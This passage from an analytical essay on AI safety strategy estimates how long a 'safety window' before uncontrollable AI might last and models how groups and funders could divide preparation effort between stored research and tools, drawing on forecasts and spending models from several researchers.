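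In 2022, Cook and Corlouer approached the window's length differently, by asking how far behind a less careful company would be when the leading company was holding back a dangerous system. Cook guessed half a year, with a 90% range from one month to two years.

People can also choose the window's length, within limits. In Greenblatt's plans, described earlier, the time for safety work is about ten years in Plan A, one to three years in Plan B, and a few months in Plan C, depending on who is willing to provide it. In Plan D nobody is willing to, so safety staff have to work around the company's schedule.

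The AI Futures Project has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction, so someone deciding what to prepare shouldn't assume a ten-year delay and has to consider how likely governments are to carry out such a plan.

### What the estimates depend on

Without a deliberate slowdown, the length of the window depends heavily on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner. Suppose the first doubling of AI's abilities after full automation takes six months, and AI becomes uncontrollable after five doublings. If each doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, all five take about 17 months. If each takes 130% as long, they take 54 months, although both cases look the same for the first six months.

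Davidson concluded from METR's findings about Anthropic that more capable AI supplies much more research labor than he had expected, but he only slightly changed his view of how much that labor adds to the total research effort. A shortage of computers for experiments could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some better algorithms may also work only in larger models, in which case researchers couldn't find them without more computing power.

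The AI Futures Project puts more emphasis on "research taste," the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Good ideas become harder to find as research advances, but AI also gets better at finding them. In the fastest scenarios, taste improves quickly enough that each doubling takes less time than the last, even without more computing power. Better coding contributes less and less because computing power still limits how fast experiments can run.

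Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such forecasts rely on benchmarks that overstate what AI can do in real work. Naam finds that the research tasks AI can complete with 80% success, as implied by benchmark trends, are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The task length in OpenAI's data also grew more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

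A constant 33-fold gap would delay the window's opening and closing by about the same amount, leaving its length unchanged, while slower growth would make the window longer. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled doesn't settle the dispute, because METR measured that progress mainly with benchmarks too.

### When it opens and how long it lasts

Most forecasts are about when AI will reach a milestone, which doesn't determine how long the window will last. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe expect AGI very soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. If they are right, the window could open early and still last for years.

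The window's opening date and its length are related, though. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives two reasons to expect slower progress after automation if automation comes later. First, AI can improve itself through better software, better chip designs or more chip production, and the software loop is the fastest and will probably be automated first. Second, if improvements are hard to find, automation comes later and progress after it is slower. Someone who changes their estimate of the opening date to an earlier one should therefore usually shorten their estimate of the window's length too, though not in proportion.

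The forecast dates have moved a great deal. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that by April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. METR's report then led the group to make a much larger change in November. Depending on the method, the group's estimates for the arrival of an AI that can replace human researchers now range from February 2027 to mid-2028.

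### Probability times the difference effort makes

To divide their effort well, people need to know how much difference it would make in each window length, even if they know exactly how likely each length is. Suppose a project raises the chance of success by eight percentage points in a six-month window and by one point in a three-year window. If the short window has a 20% chance and the long one has an 80% chance, the short window contributes 1.6 points to the project's expected benefit and the long one contributes 0.8.

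This can favor the less likely window by a wide margin. For example, if the simple model's S-shaped curve puts an even chance of success at 40 months of useful work, success in a three-year window is almost certain without extra preparation. Twelve extra months of preparation then matter only in the six-month window, where using them all for stored work raises the chance of success from 2% to 7%.

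If an even chance of success takes 120 months, the six-month window is hopeless with or without the preparation. In the three-year window, putting all the preparation into better tools raises the chance of success from 14% to 95%. Someone who knew the problem was that hard should prepare for the three-year window even if the six-month one were 80% likely. The jump is so large because the example uses a steep curve, but a gentler one could lead to the same choice.

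Forethought applies this kind of weighting to three dates by which AI research might be fully automated: 2027, 2035 and 2045. It calls a strategy's expected impact in a given scenario its "leverage." The usual argument for concentrating on early arrival is that fewer people are working on that case and the risk of an AI takeover is higher. Forethought accepts both points but replies that later arrival gives people time to accumulate money and staff and understand the problem better.

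The reply about money is weaker than it looks. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, a major source of AI safety funding, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year, which would multiply its resources by between two and six over eight years. But if the rest of the field grew equally fast, each dollar would achieve less, and with logarithmic returns this would cancel out the gain from having more dollars.

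Forethought argues that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. Two of its researchers estimated the chance of a nearly ideal future for each arrival date, assuming no takeover. They multiplied together the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to enough people with good values, and avoiding serious mistakes as those people work out what they want and bargain with others.

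| Arrival of automated AI research | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The first researcher's inputs for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, which doesn't change the order. The estimates differ by up to a factor of five, but in both, preventing a takeover is 30% to 50% more valuable in 2035 than in 2027. If the two dates were equally likely, someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should concentrate on 2027 only if they could cut it by at least about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

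Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now may well meet that condition. Funders are less likely to, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. People trying to improve a future without a takeover should probably plan for arrival more than ten years away, because a takeover is then less likely to ruin their work. Forethought's researchers warn that they might have ranked the scenarios differently on a different day.

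The case against assuming that early arrival matters most is convincing, but only part of it applies to window length. A slower transition gives institutions more time to respond whenever it begins. But in Forethought's estimates, late arrival loses value mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, would have more influence, and that depends mostly on the date. A three-year window that opened in 2027 would provide much of the benefit of slower progress without giving China another decade to catch up.

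### Planning for a broad range

Ord argues that people shouldn't choose between short and long timelines. Informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of dates, and many of them give broad ranges themselves. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away.

He uses Kokotajlo's earlier forecast of when AI will match top human experts at nearly every mental task. The forecast gave a 28% chance of this happening during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of being wrong.

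That forecast is now out of date, since Kokotajlo was among the forecasters who in November gave probabilities of 35% to 65% for reaching much the same milestone before 2028. The change makes early arrival more important, but it also supports Ord's argument, because a probability that can change so much within a year is a poor basis for a plan that works for only one date.

Ord also defends projects that take years to pay off. A book needs about five years to have much effect, and he saw only a 20% chance that transformative AI would come sooner, so a book kept 80% of its expected value. Writing one was therefore the right choice if, ignoring that risk, it would be at least 1.25 times as valuable as the best quick project. If that chance were 70%, the book would have to be more than 3.3 times as valuable.

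Ord distinguishes hedging against early arrival from betting on it. He thinks governments and universities do too little hedging, while people who already work on AI risk may have moved from hedging to betting. Mowshowitz similarly rejects plans that need more time than 2027 may allow, as well as plans that have no fallback if the crucial events come later. A plan for the safety window can fail in the same two ways. A research program that produces no results for two years is useless in a six-month window, and a group that exhausts its staff and savings in six months can do little with the rest of a three-year window.

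### A spending model from 2022

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* used a simple model to calculate how quickly a funder should spend on safety research, with the amount chosen once a decade. With AGI expected around 2050, the best spending rate peaked at 3% of the funder's capital a year. With AGI expected within a decade, it was 5%. The model assumed that a funder can turn any amount of money into research instantly, so a short window did not make the money harder to use.

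Cook and Corlouer's model was more realistic. A single funder divides money between research and influence over AI developers, and both stocks decay. With Cook's best guesses, they change each year by

research: x^0.3 − 0.03R

influence: c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Here x and y are the yearly spending on research and influence, R and I are the existing stocks of each, and c falls as more people compete for influence. The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 give spending strongly diminishing returns. The last term in each line is the decay, which halves influence in 2.8 years and research in about 23. The two stocks together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness.

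Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and up to 35% if AGI was likely by 2030 and safety was hard. They estimated that the community was spending at most 3%.

Another version of the model includes a "fire alarm" that tells the funder exactly when AGI will arrive. The alarm comes a fixed time before AGI, so the period between them is like a safety window that everybody recognizes at once. An alarm six months ahead raised the model's measure of success by 36%, and one a year ahead raised it by 56%. This measure is the probability of success with a small discount for later dates, so a 36% rise would turn a 20% chance into about 27%. The two results don't isolate the value of a longer warning, because the funder could also spend more of its money after the one-year alarm (20%) than after the six-month alarm (10%).

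The prospect of an alarm also made it best to spend more beforehand, which is surprising because we might expect the funder to save its money until it knew AGI was close. Cook and Corlouer don't explain the result, but two reasons seem likely given their inputs.

Two assumptions favor spending before the alarm. The first is that extra money adds very little research during the alarm. Cook expected panic, secrecy and a shortage of people able to help, and therefore reduced the exponent on research spending from 0.3 to 0.05. A funder with a tenth as much to spend during the alarm would then still get 89% as much research, so it has little reason to save. The second is that earlier research speeds up research during the alarm, which becomes 1.23 times as fast when the existing stock of research doubles.

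A follow-up Cook added a month later supports this explanation. It draws most inputs at random from ranges and makes money as productive during the alarm as before it. Cook wrote that the best spending rate would probably have been higher without the alarm, so the alarm seems a reason to save in this version. If research scales with money to the power of 0.3, a funder with a tenth of the money gets half as much research. The best simple schedule in the follow-up was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterward, still well above what funders were spending.

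Whether to save money for the window therefore depends on what it will buy then. In 2022 it was reasonable to think it would buy little, because a funder can't hire and train good researchers in six months. Forethought now points out that if an AI can do a job, a funder can employ as many equally skilled copies as it can pay for. That is a good reason to save some money, provided that companies will sell access and somebody can check the work.

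Several other inputs are out of date. Cook and Corlouer used 2040 as a middle estimate for AGI. More than half of the $32.3 billion they counted as available to effective altruism was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, who lost nearly all of it the following month when his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. By default, the model doesn't include AI speeding up safety research. A 23-year half-life looks far too long for research tied to particular AI systems. The spending rates are no longer useful as advice, but the explanation for the alarm result is still useful.

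### Placing twelve months of effort

We can use the simple model to estimate how much a group gives up by hedging. Suppose the group has twelve months of effort to use before the window opens, and thinks windows of 6 and 36 months are equally likely. It can do stored work, half of which will still be usable when the window opens, or build tools that raise the speed of work during the window by 2% for each month of effort, as in the earlier test-bed example. The other numbers and the measure of gains are unchanged.

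| Stored work and tools | 6-month window | 36-month window | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months and 0 | 0.251 | 0.053 | 0.152 | 0.053 |
| 6 months and 6 | 0.178 | 0.126 | 0.152 | 0.126 |
| 4 months and 8 | 0.152 | 0.149 | 0.150 | 0.149 |
| 0 months and 12 | 0.098 | 0.194 | 0.146 | 0.098 |

How the group divides its effort hardly changes the average gain, but it changes the worst-case gain a lot. An even split between stored work and tools has the same average gain as putting everything into stored work, and more than twice the gain in the worse case. If the group spends four months on stored work and eight on tools, it gains about 0.15 whichever window it gets.

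Hedging reduces the average gain so little only because the group has no idea which window to expect. The next table shows the average gains if the group is 80% confident in one window.

| Choice | 80% confident in 6 months | 80% confident in 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| All stored work | 0.212 | 0.092 |
| Even split | 0.167 | 0.136 |
| All tools | 0.117 | 0.175 |

Specializing now has a clearly higher average gain, and a group that hedges gives up about a fifth of what it could have gained. A mixture has the highest average gain only if the chance of the six-month window is between about 44% and 52%. Above that range the group should do only stored work, and below it only tools. But few people could say whether the chance is 40% or 60%. At either figure, an even split gives up less than a tenth of the best average gain, which is a reasonable loss to accept for protection against being wrong.

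Lifland's December 2025 estimate has three ranges, which we can treat as windows of 6, 24 and 48 months with chances of 30%, 30% and 40%. The average gain is then 0.164 from tools and 0.115 from stored work. If the chance of the shortest window doubled to 60% and the others shrank in proportion, the average gain would be 0.136 from tools and 0.173 from stored work. A large enough change in the forecasts can therefore change which kind of work is more valuable, so a group should prefer projects whose staff can switch from one kind to the other.

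In both windows, cutting the response lag by a month is worth six months of stored work, as before, and at least a month and a half of work on tools. If the group can make that cut with less than a month and a half of effort, it should do so before anything else in the table, whichever window it expects.

An organization also doesn't have to hedge on its own. If one is good at building tools and another at research, each can specialize, and their combined effort will be evenly split. This works only if they know each other's plans. If every organization does stored work because the short window seems slightly more likely, nobody will have built the tools.

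### Minimax regret

People who don't trust any probability for the window's length can use minimax regret. Regret is how much less a choice gains than the best choice would have gained in the same window. The rule is to take the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest.

If the group does only stored work and the window lasts three years, it gains 0.053 when it could have gained 0.194, a regret of 0.141. If it builds only tools and the window lasts six months, its regret is 0.153. With an even split, the regret is at most 0.074. The split that minimizes the worst-case regret is 6.2 months of stored work and 5.8 of tools, with a regret of 0.071 in either window.

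Someone who maximizes expected value would reject the rule because it ignores probability. The group would make the same choice whether the six-month window had a 50% or a 5% chance, and at 5% it would spend half its effort on something it probably won't need. Anyone with good evidence about the window's length should use that evidence.

Someone who cares only about improving the worst outcome would also reject the rule. The six-month window is the worst case because the group ends up with much less useful work in it than in the three-year window, whatever it prepares. This person would put all twelve months into stored work, which improves the six-month outcome the most but has the smallest gain in the table if the window turns out to be long.

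The rule is also sensitive to which window lengths the group considers. Adding a two-month window, in which tools are worthless, raises the solution from 6.2 months of stored work to 8.6, even if that window has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring. Before using the rule, the group therefore needs some idea of the lengths' probabilities to decide which are likely enough to include.
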